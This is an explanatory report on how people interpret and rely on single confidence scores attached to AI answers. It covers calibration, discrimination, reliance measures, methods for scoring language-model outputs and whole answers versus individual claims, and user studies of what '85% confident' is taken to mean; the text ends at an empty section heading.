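# Do people over-trust or distrust AI outputs that carry a single confidence score?

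## What a confidence score is and what counts as over-trust or distrust

A confidence score is a number that an AI system attaches to an output to indicate how likely it is to be right. Classifiers, which sort cases into a few categories, have long produced a score for each decision. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, write free text, and some assistants now put a score under a whole answer. The score should help a person decide whether to use the answer, check it or leave it. But a person may accept a wrong answer because the score looked high enough, or reject a good one because the score looked too low.

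Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner asks an AI assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The assistant replies in ten sentences that cover what the two drugs do, why combining them raises the risk of bleeding, which painkiller to take instead, and how much of it to take per day. A single line below the reply reads "85% confident".

That line is a single confidence score, meaning one number, or one level such as "high", for the whole output. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, call it output-level uncertainty. In their experiment on medical questions, they showed it as a bar beside the answer and got the number by asking the model to rate its own response. They point out that research on showing uncertainty to people developed around classifiers, whose output is a single label. The ibuprofen answer contains perhaps a dozen claims, each of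 which can be right or wrong on its own, but a single score covers them all.

The score applies to a single answer and should change from one answer to the next, unlike the system's overall accuracy, which is the share of all its answers that are right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, emphasize this difference because a high accuracy figure may make people more willing to accept a system's advice in general without helping them tell good advice from bad. Their participants therefore saw a message for each case giving the number of times out of ten that the model was right about people similar to the one on the screen.

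A confident tone is different from a confidence score. An assistant can write "never combine these drugs" or "it may be wise to avoid combining these drugs", and neither wording necessarily reflects how often the assistant is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and assured prose as fact. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, also treat hedging as a way of communicating that is distinct from calibration. The person with the sore knee may therefore read ten unhedged statements above a score that implies a 15% chance of error.

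### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often outputs with that confidence are right. If an assistant's scores are well calibrated, about 85 of every hundred answers marked "85% confident" are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) stress in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that good calibration does not imply good discrimination.

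A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But the score doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists this among the ways to "cheat" calibration.

Suppose the same model instead gives 99% to each of its 70 right answers and 90% to each of its 30 wrong ones. The scores discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers but are terribly calibrated. A reader who takes the 90% at face value expects 27 of those 30 answers to be right, but all 30 are wrong. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem in medicine, where a model ranks patients correctly by risk but consistently overestimates their chance of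 disease.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. The model that always attaches 70% therefore gets 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the model with 99% and 90% gets 1.0. A less extreme model might attach 90% to fifty answers, 45 of them right, and 50% to the other fifty, 25 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated and still gets 70 questions right in all, and its AUROC is about 0.74.

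The two defects also differ in whether users can correct for them. A user who learns that a 90% score on a particular system means the answer is wrong can interpret its scores differently. But if every answer has the same score, reinterpreting it won't help the user tell which answers are more likely to be right.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. This distinction goes back to research on autopilots and factory controls, above all *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable. On its account, beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine and intend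 to use it but not have time to switch it on.

People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust the bank's adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Similarly, someone with a sore knee at midnight and no pharmacist to ask may follow an AI assistant's advice without trusting the assistant.

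The distinction between trust and reliance matters because researchers don't always keep to it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two studies that set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine's predictions, and the other used a questionnaire. Researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people will act on their answers, and those who measure only behaviour may wrongly infer an attitude from it. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use the word "trust" throughout but measure what participants did, so their findings concern reliance.

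Lee and See call it overtrust when a person's trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. They add a second property, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between higher and lower levels of capability. These two properties closely parallel those of a score. Someone who trusts every answer from a 70% accurate assistant to the same middling degree has the right average level of trust but no resolution. Calibrated trust must also rise and fall with the system's reliability from case to case.

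### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the trouble with agreement

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output that the person should have checked or rejected. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that would have helped. In their 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse, and some papers still use those terms. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and a low confidence score on a good answer is a similar kind of false alarm.

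The agreement rate, the share of trials in which a person's final answer matches the AI's, does not measure over-reliance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show why in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, using the example of an AI that advises on ten yes-or-no decisions and gets seven right. A person who always follows it also gets seven right but accepts all three errors, while a person who always overrides it gets three right.

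Between those extremes, the agreement rate shows very little about whether people rely on the AI appropriately. If an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and someone follows it in seven, they may have accepted exactly the seven right recommendations and made ten right decisions. Or they may have accepted all three wrong recommendations and rejected three right ones, which leaves four right decisions and involves both over-reliance and under-reliance. A very high agreement rate can also be appropriate, since a user who never makes a mistake will agree 95% of the time with an AI that is right 95% of the time. To detect over-reliance or under-reliance, a researcher has to count separately how often people accept wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones.

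Even the separate counts can record sensible decisions as over-reliance. Suppose that answers scored 85% are right 85% of the time, and that a person has no way to check them and would be right only half the time alone. The person does best to accept every such answer. About 15 in 100 will be wrong, and a simple tally counts each of those as over-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the errors differently for this reason. Their reliance level is the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and maximises the expected payoff. Whoever is above that level over-relies, and whoever is below it under-relies. They then split a person's lost payoff into two parts:

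- Reliance loss, (R − M) / Δ, comes from following the AI too often or too seldom.
- Discrimination loss, (M − B) / Δ, comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Here R is the best achievable expected payoff and B is what the person achieved. M is the best payoff open to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person did but picks the cases perfectly. Δ is the gain from choosing between the human and the AI case by case, compared with always following whichever is better on average. Two users may each side with the AI in 12 of 20 disagreements, but the first does so in the cases where the AI has the better chance of being right, while the second picks cases at random. They have the same reliance level, but only the second has a discrimination loss.

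This definition is more defensible but hard to apply, because the data must let researchers work out the best available decision in each case. They can do this for yes-or-no tasks with recorded first answers, but can hardly do it for a ten-sentence passage about painkillers.

### The usual experiment and what it measures

Most experiments use a design from older research on how people take advice from other people. The participant, or "judge", first answers a question alone. Some participants then see the answer of an AI, the "advisor", with a confidence score, and others see it without one. Each participant then keeps or changes their first answer. Researchers compare the groups to measure the effect of the score.

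In Zhang and colleagues' version, people guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from each band of model confidence, because a random sample would have contained few low-confidence cases. As a result, the model was right in 75% of the experiment's trials, compared with 84% on ordinary test data. Villavicencio and colleagues used eight medical questions and paired half of them with wrong AI answers. Raw acceptance rates from such designs can't be applied directly to daily use.

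Without the person's first answer, nobody can tell whether the AI changed anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists the eight possible outcomes and shows how two counting methods classify them. The last column follows Schemmer and colleagues, who leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Ignoring the first answer | Using the first answer |
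|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
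| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

In the top row, the person was wrong, the AI was wrong in the same way, and the person's answer didn't change. Calling that over-reliance blames the AI's influence for a mistake the person had already made. Schoeffer and colleagues nonetheless prefer designs that show the AI's recommendation together with the task. They argue that people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it, and that many real decisions involve no independent first answer. The person with the sore knee, for example, asked because they had no answer.

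*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the standard formulas. Agreement is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer. For example, a participant who answers 20 questions, initially agrees with the AI on 12 and switches on four of the other eight has 80% agreement and 50% switching. Zhang and colleagues consider switching the stricter measure because initial matches raise agreement even though the participant may have known those answers already. Neither measure shows whether the four switches were to right or wrong answers.

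Accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, measures the outcome but can mislead about the cause, since it may rise merely because people follow a good AI more often, even when it is wrong. Researchers therefore use two more ratios. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right; failing to switch is under-reliance. The second is how often people keep their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong; failing to keep it is over-reliance.

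Trust ratings measure how people feel about the system as a whole. Participants respond to a series of statements about the system in a questionnaire, and the researcher adds up or averages their responses. In many studies, participants also report how sure they are of their own answers.

All the behavioural measures assume that an output is right or wrong as a whole and that a person accepts or rejects all of it. Ibrahim and colleagues object that people use generated text in pieces. Someone may heed the warning about ibuprofen but ignore the suggested dose of the alternative, and neither agreement nor switching can capture this partial use.

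### One number, two errors

Two people might each receive a medical answer labeled "85% confident". The first answer gives a wrong daily dose, and its reader takes that dose because they regard 85% as close to certain. The second answer, which advises against ibuprofen, is entirely correct, but its reader thinks a 15% chance of error is far too high when bleeding is a risk, so they ignore the answer and take the ibuprofen. People differ in what they take such a number to mean and in what they stand to lose.

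A study that counted only accepted errors would miss the second reader's distrust, since a person who rejects everything never over-relies, and one that counted only rejected correct answers would miss the first reader's over-trust. Lowering the score wouldn't help both readers either. At 60%, the first might stop and look up the dose, but the second would have even less reason to keep a correct answer.

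## What one number can and cannot say about a whole answer

Developers can get a confidence score for a language model's answer, such as "85% confident", in three common ways. They can calculate it from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, ask the model for it, or have the model answer several times and measure how much the answers agree.

### Three ways to produce a score

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Every token in the finished answer therefore has a probability. Suppose a short answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. Their product, 0.68, is the probability that the model writes exactly that answer. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so an answer of 200 tokens at 0.98 each has a product below 0.02, even if every statement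 in it is true. Developers therefore often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) calls this length-normalised scoring. Converting the average back to a probability gives the geometric mean, which is 0.91 for the short answer and 0.98 for the long one.

A confidence score computed as the geometric mean of token probabilities measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to truth. If a model splits its probability between "avoid" and "do not take", the score drops even though both are correct. A serious error can also barely affect the score. If 29 tokens in a sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the token for the number of milligrams has a probability of 0.30, the geometric mean is still 0.95.

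A variant called P(True) avoids some of this. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the score. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) points out that for many widely used models, the only available measure is the confidence the model states when asked.

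A developer can simply ask a model how confident it is in its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prompts the model with a question and its previous answer, and has it choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Other prompts request a percentage. The model returns a single value however many claims the answer contains, so the developer doesn't have to combine separate scores. But a rating of 85% for "the answer" could mean either that 85% of the claims are right or that there is an 85% chance that all of them are.

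To measure agreement, the developer asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) drew three extra answers to each trivia question and took the share that matched the original, so the score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Exact matching fails on longer text because two answers can state the same fact in different words. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods including semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples in each group. Ten samples with the same meaning give 0, a split of eight to two gives 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. Higher values mean less confidence,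 so the developer has to invert and rescale the result before showing it as a confidence score.

### Ten claims and one average

Suppose an answer makes ten statistically independent claims, each with a 0.95 chance of being right. On average, 95% of the claims will be right, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or only about 0.60. Both figures are correct, and a developer could print either under the answer.

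Now suppose nine of the claims have a 0.99 chance of being right and the tenth has 0.40. The average is 0.93, almost the same as before, but the chance that all ten are right falls to 0.37. If the weak claim is the daily dose of a painkiller, the reader sees "93% confident" above a dose that is probably wrong.

The chance that a whole answer is right also depends on whether its claims are independent. Ten claims that each have a 0.95 chance of being right may all depend on the same thing, such as whether the model identified the right drug. If they are always all right or all wrong together, the chance that all ten are right is also 0.95. At the other extreme, no answer contains more than one error, and the chance that all ten are right is only 0.50.

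| Answer | Average of the claims | Weakest claim | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims at 0.95, independent | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Ten claims at 0.95 that stand or fall together | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nine claims at 0.99 and one at 0.40, independent | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The claims in a real answer are probably partly dependent on one another. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where only one output is correct and a program can check every element. When they altered elements partway through an output, models that continued from the altered text made more mistakes later on. Multiplying the claims' probabilities as if they were independent will therefore tend to understate the chance that the whole answer is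 right.

A reader who sees only "85% confident" can't tell how likely each claim in the answer is to be right. Take an answer with ten independent and equally likely claims. If 85% is the average probability that a claim is right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.20. If 85% is the chance that all ten are right, each claim has a probability of about 0.98. Even a reader who knows which of these the developer meant can't tell whether the doubt is spread evenly or concentrated in one sentence, or which sentence that is. An average also gives a dose the same weight as a passing remark about how the drug works. And an answer can leave out a vital warning even if every claim it makes is correct.

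### How well the scores track correctness

This arithmetic is right only if the claims' probabilities are accurate. But studies from 2026 show that models' scores range from very informative to nearly useless, depending on the model, the questions and how the model is asked.

The best results come from short factual questions. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions, and each model got a little over 90% right. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, so a right answer nearly always had a higher score than a wrong one. These are rough estimates because each model made fewer than ten errors. Agreement among samples had a much lower AUROC, at 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. If a model has learned something false, asking it again won't reveal the error. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two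 of Sonnet's eight, all three extra samples repeated the same wrong answer.

Stated confidence did far worse in Kumaran's experiments at Google DeepMind, which used harder questions. The experiments tested four models that answer without writing out their reasoning (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The AUROC (0.5 is chance) was between 0.51 and 0.68 for their stated numerical confidence and between 0.62 and 0.80 for their token probabilities.

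Kumaran then showed each model its answer and had it choose between committing to that answer and saying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The AUROC for the choice was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, including some with the four reasoning models tested. Token probabilities showed no such gap.

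The gap could arise simply because the model withholds its answer whenever its estimate of being correct falls below some level. The estimate would then determine the choice, so it would predict the choice better than it predicts correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to include a readiness to stand by an answer that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

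In the reasoning models, though, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran's explanation is that these models' uncertainty is spread over their long reasoning, so the probability of the final token captures little of it.

Models are also more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models exam questions with four options. They presented the same answer as either the model's or the user's, and asked the model how confident it was in that answer. Confidence in the model's "own" answers was higher by an average of 16 points when measured with P(True), 18 points when the model stated a percentage and 27 points when it used verbal labels. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias,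 with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

The researchers also asked for each model's confidence in each of the four options separately. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. When the options were presented as the model's own answers, the totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. Presenting them as the user's answers lowered the averages to between 135% and 243%. This improvement needs no retraining, but the totals are still far too high.

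The training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant is part of the problem. In the same study, this training raised accuracy by 3.7 points but worsened expected calibration error by 13 points. That error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured after sorting answers into bands by confidence and weighting each band by its number of answers.

The confidence a model states does not reliably reflect its token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. They correlated at 0.48 when each was averaged over whole tasks, but the average correlation was only 0.135 for individual questions, which are what a user cares about. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the worst failures where a model reported high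 confidence even though its accuracy was low and its token probabilities were widely spread.

Some of the lost information exists inside the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which simple classifiers, trained on the internal activity of small models, separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. On the same questions, the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers at close to chance level.

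The confidence scores that models state cluster near the top of the scale. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven small models stated a confidence of 95% or more in over 87% of their usable replies. The numerical format may contribute to this. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that in situations that called for uncertainty, a model wrongly expressed certainty 80% of the time when it had to give a number, compared with 14% when it used words.

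Frontier models also have this problem, but to different degrees. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several of them a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same average stated confidence, 97.9% and 97.8%, but GPT-5.6-sol got 97.1% of the answers right and Gemini only 84.3%. Anthropic's Fable 5 also got 97.1% right, but its average stated confidence was only 89.3%. Someone who takes these confidence scores at face value would trust Gemini too much and Fable too little.

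Scores can also change when the answer does not. This matters most where a product acts on a threshold, for example by showing a warning below 80%. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence again, using two other wordings of the request that meant the same thing. The score moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and the scores for between 4% and 9% of answers crossed 0.8.

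Irrelevant text has a larger effect. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took Qwen3-32B's unfinished solutions to maths problems and asked the model how confident it was in them. With no irrelevant text, it gave the highest score to 62% of the solutions. With about 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare inserted before the problem, it gave the highest score to 90% of the same solutions. Unrelated earlier turns in a conversation raised the figure to 78%. The confidence score a user sees may therefore depend partly on what they were chatting about beforehand.

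Thresholds also transfer poorly from one kind of question to another. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds meant to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the share they caught. When they used Llama 3 8B's stated confidence on trivia questions, the share caught missed the target by 17 percentage points on average, even with thresholds set on other questions from the same collection. With thresholds set on maths problems, it missed by 28 points. Semantic entropy missed by much less, about 4 and 7 points respectively.

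### Scoring claims instead of whole answers

Bakman and colleagues argue that a single score for a long response is "both impractical and undesirable". They say one score is enough for "Who is the author of the novel 1984?", but "Who is George Orwell?" calls for many claims, some of which may be right and others invented. Amit and colleagues add that when most of a long output is correct, correcting the faulty parts is more efficient than discarding all of it. A reader who sees a low score on the ibuprofen answer has to check a dozen claims or discard them all, including the sound warning about bleeding.

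The alternative is to score each claim, which Bouchard and colleagues describe as a three-stage pipeline. First, a language model splits the answer into short statements that each make one claim. Second, each claim gets a score. In one of the most successful methods, the researchers had the model answer the original question ten more times, used a second model to estimate how strongly each new answer supported the claim, and averaged the estimates. Third, the developer can combine the claim scores into one number for the whole answer or use them separately.

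They tried this with five models on biographies and on factual topics in science and geography. The best method in each setting had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80 for individual claims, which is useful but far from reliable. Even so, deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. A single score for the whole answer can't support such editing because it doesn't indicate which claims to delete.

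The gain in accuracy doesn't show how many true claims were deleted. Out of 100 claims, about 72 were right at the start. About 45 of the 50 that remained were right, so the filter removed more true claims (about 27) than false ones (about 23).

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to list its claims as it reasons and to give each a confidence that matches the facts. Without such training, a model's scores can look sensible even when it gives false claims high confidence. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims with a confidence for each. The claims that Wikipedia supported averaged 0.92, and the five that it contradicted averaged 0.83. Five is too few for a precise estimate, but a reader who skims for low numbers would easily miss a false claim at 0.83.

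Scoring each claim separately also exposes errors that an average hides. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) measured calibration for single claims and for whole answers, comparing each whole-answer score with the share of the answer's claims that were right. For biographies by Mistral 7B, one scoring method had an expected calibration error of 8% on whole answers and 25% on single claims. Claim scores that are too high and too low can cancel out in the average, so a well-calibrated score for a whole answer doesn't imply well-calibrated scores for its claims.

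But smaller units aren't always easier to judge. Amit and colleagues found that confidence largely failed to separate right from wrong for single elements, such as one entry in a matrix, even where it worked better for whole lines. A developer who splits an answer as finely as possible may get scores that look precise but contain little information.

Defenders of the single score can point out that it takes little computation and is good enough for ranking. Asking for a number takes one short reply, while scoring 25 claims against ten extra answers takes 250 comparisons, on top of generating those answers and splitting the original into claims. For ranking, the score has to discriminate between better and worse answers, but it doesn't have to be calibrated. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times. A majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting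 each vote by the model's stated confidence raised this to 78.3%, although the researchers warn against reading the scores as probabilities.

Long answers can also be ranked, but with less certainty. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests on biographies, the average of the claim scores correlated at up to 0.74 with the share of correct claims. A method that needs less computation, because it compares whole answers without splitting them into claims, had correlations of 0.54 to 0.67. On science and geography, the best correlation for each model was only 0.37 to 0.62. Results for length-normalised token probability varied widely between models. On the biographies, its correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini but 0.03 for both Gemini models.

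Using the weakest claim's score instead of the average lowered the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17, because one doubtful claim is a poor guide to an answer's overall quality. The researchers note that the weakest claim's score may still be better in high-risk settings, where a single unsupported claim can do harm.

The reply is strongest for short answers. If an answer makes only one claim, the average, the weakest claim and the chance that everything is right are all the same number, so there is no problem of combining claims. For long answers, the reply's strength depends on who is using the score. A company whose staff can review 100 out of 10,000 answers can sort them by a single score and start with the lowest. The person with the sore knee has only one answer, and they couldn't tell whether the dose is right from the fact that the answer ranks above most others.

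## What people take the number to mean

The person with the sore knee sees only "85% confident" under the answer about ibuprofen and has to guess what the developer meant by it. The most detailed evidence on what people guess comes from *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with eight chatbot users, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

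### Four readings of 85%

The interviews took an hour each. The participants were aged 16 to 29 and used AI tools weekly or daily. The researchers showed them mock-ups of a chat about a medication's side effects, in which the first reply had high confidence and the second had low. Different versions showed the confidence as a label, as a percentage (85% or 30%), as a label with a drop-down explanation, or in the wording of the reply itself.

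All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or how much of the answer came from the source it cited. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between interpretations during the interview, apparently without noticing.

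A sensible person would do a different amount of checking under each reading. Suppose the ibuprofen answer makes ten claims.

| What the reader takes "85% confident" to mean | What that implies | What is worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| There is an 85% chance that the whole answer is right | The answer probably contains no errors | Claims that could do serious harm if wrong |
| 85% of the answer is right | One or two of the ten claims are wrong | Every claim the reader means to act on |
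| 85% of the answer matches its source | The answer is only as good as the source | The source, and anything that didn't come from it |
| The AI has already checked the answer | Few errors remain | Little or nothing |

The first two readings differ enough to change a decision. One of the ten claims is the daily dose of the alternative painkiller. If the claims are independent and equally likely to be right, the dose has about a 2% chance of being wrong under the first reading and a 15% chance under the second. Suppose the reader considers a wrong dose 20 times as bad as the bother of looking it up. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of error is above 5%, so this reader should check under the second reading but not the first.

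The fourth reading is the most dangerous, and Warren and colleagues warn that people who hold it will probably check too little. Both the third and fourth readings are false for most scores, because none of the three common ways to produce a score checks the answer against an outside source.

Misreadings can also lead to distrust. Someone who takes a score of 85% to mean that 85% of the claims are right will think the answer contains errors but not know where they are, and might reasonably give up on it. One interviewee, asked about a medication question, wanted a percentage rather than a label but added that for their own health "I would want it to be 100%". A well-calibrated system will rarely give that score, so a person with this standard will reject many correct answers.

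### A percentage of what?

People had the same trouble with weather forecasts long before chatbots. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of ten days with conditions like tomorrow's. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. The most common answer in all four European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and others thought it would rain in 30% of the region.

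People who make either of these mistakes treat a possibility as a certainty. Someone who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean rain for 30% of the time is sure it will rain and unsure only about how long it will last. Similarly, someone who takes "85% confident" to mean that 85% of the answer is correct is sure the answer contains mistakes.

Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the missing reference class, the set of cases that the percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist then began saying that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, which seemed to put people more at ease. Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, also point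 to the percentage format, which can express either a chance or a proportion.

An assistant could name its reference class by writing "of every 100 answers with this score, about 85 are entirely right". This wording rules out the other three readings, at least for people who take in the whole sentence. But it might not help much. *Not as gloomy as we thought*, a later paper on rain forecasts, notes that earlier attempts to clarify the forecast with new formats and explanations had improved understanding only slightly, if at all.

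The same paper gives a reason to think that surveys exaggerate the confusion. The researchers suspected that people avoided the correct option because "30% of the days like tomorrow" is an awkward phrase, so they replaced it with one about the share of forecasts that predict rain and asked 114 Americans. This time 59% chose the correct option, and in a second question 73% recognised that it might not rain at all. Awkward options can't account for the answers in Warren and colleagues' interviews, because the interviewees explained confidence in their own words. Those interviews show that these readings exist, but a sample of eight young people can't show how common each one is.

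People who interpret a number differently don't always act differently. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain had to be before people would take an umbrella. The average was 56% among those who chose the meteorologists' interpretation, 54% among those who thought the number referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to region. Readers of AI answers might likewise have a rough idea of which scores are good enough, whatever they think a score means. Warren and colleagues didn't test whether people who interpret a score differently also differ in how much they check.

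Professional fact-checkers can find confidence scores confusing too. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, some of whom use tools that estimate how likely an image or text is to be AI-generated. Four didn't understand how such scores were calculated or how to interpret them, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare "70%" would make them more sceptical, but that they would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as a source whose author had often retracted papers. A third, by contrast, had been about 50% sure that something was AI-generated and became more confident when the tool gave it a high score.

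Radiologists have a similar problem with scores for the likelihood of disease. In the commentary *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) point out that one program for reading mammograms uses a scale from 1 to 10 while another uses percentages, and that an update can change what a program's scores mean. They propose showing error rates from the hospital's own past cases beside each score. In their example, there is no cancer in 98% of the mammograms that score 0.2 or higher, and there is cancer in 0.24% of those that score lower. A radiologist who sees these rates won't mistake 0.2 for a 20% chance of cancer. The proposal is still a hypothesis, and they describe an experiment that could test it.

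### Wanting a score without asking for one

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used at least one of nine chatbots every month. In the previous 30 days, 81% had noticed a false or inaccurate answer, though a third of those surveyed said this happened "sometimes" and another 27% said "rarely". Nearly everyone checked answers some of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did.

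The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had written about the topic. Asking the chatbot for a confidence level and comparing several chatbots were the two least common.

Yet many said they would want to know when a chatbot was not confident. The share who considered this important was 79% for health, 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial planning, 59% for everyday questions such as recipes, and 42% for role-play and games.

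These results don't contradict each other. Asking for a rating takes an extra message, and many users may never have thought of it, whereas the question about importance described a warning they would get without any effort, which is easy to say yes to. One interview participant would use the warning to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which suggests that people would treat the score as a guide to where to put their effort rather than as evidence that an answer is right. That is a good use of a number that separates right from wrong answers reasonably well.

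Survey respondents as a group didn't lean strongly towards either over-trust or distrust. They averaged 3.10 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) when asked whether they assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise. However, these answers are self-reported, and people may say they check more than they do.

### A small effect on belief

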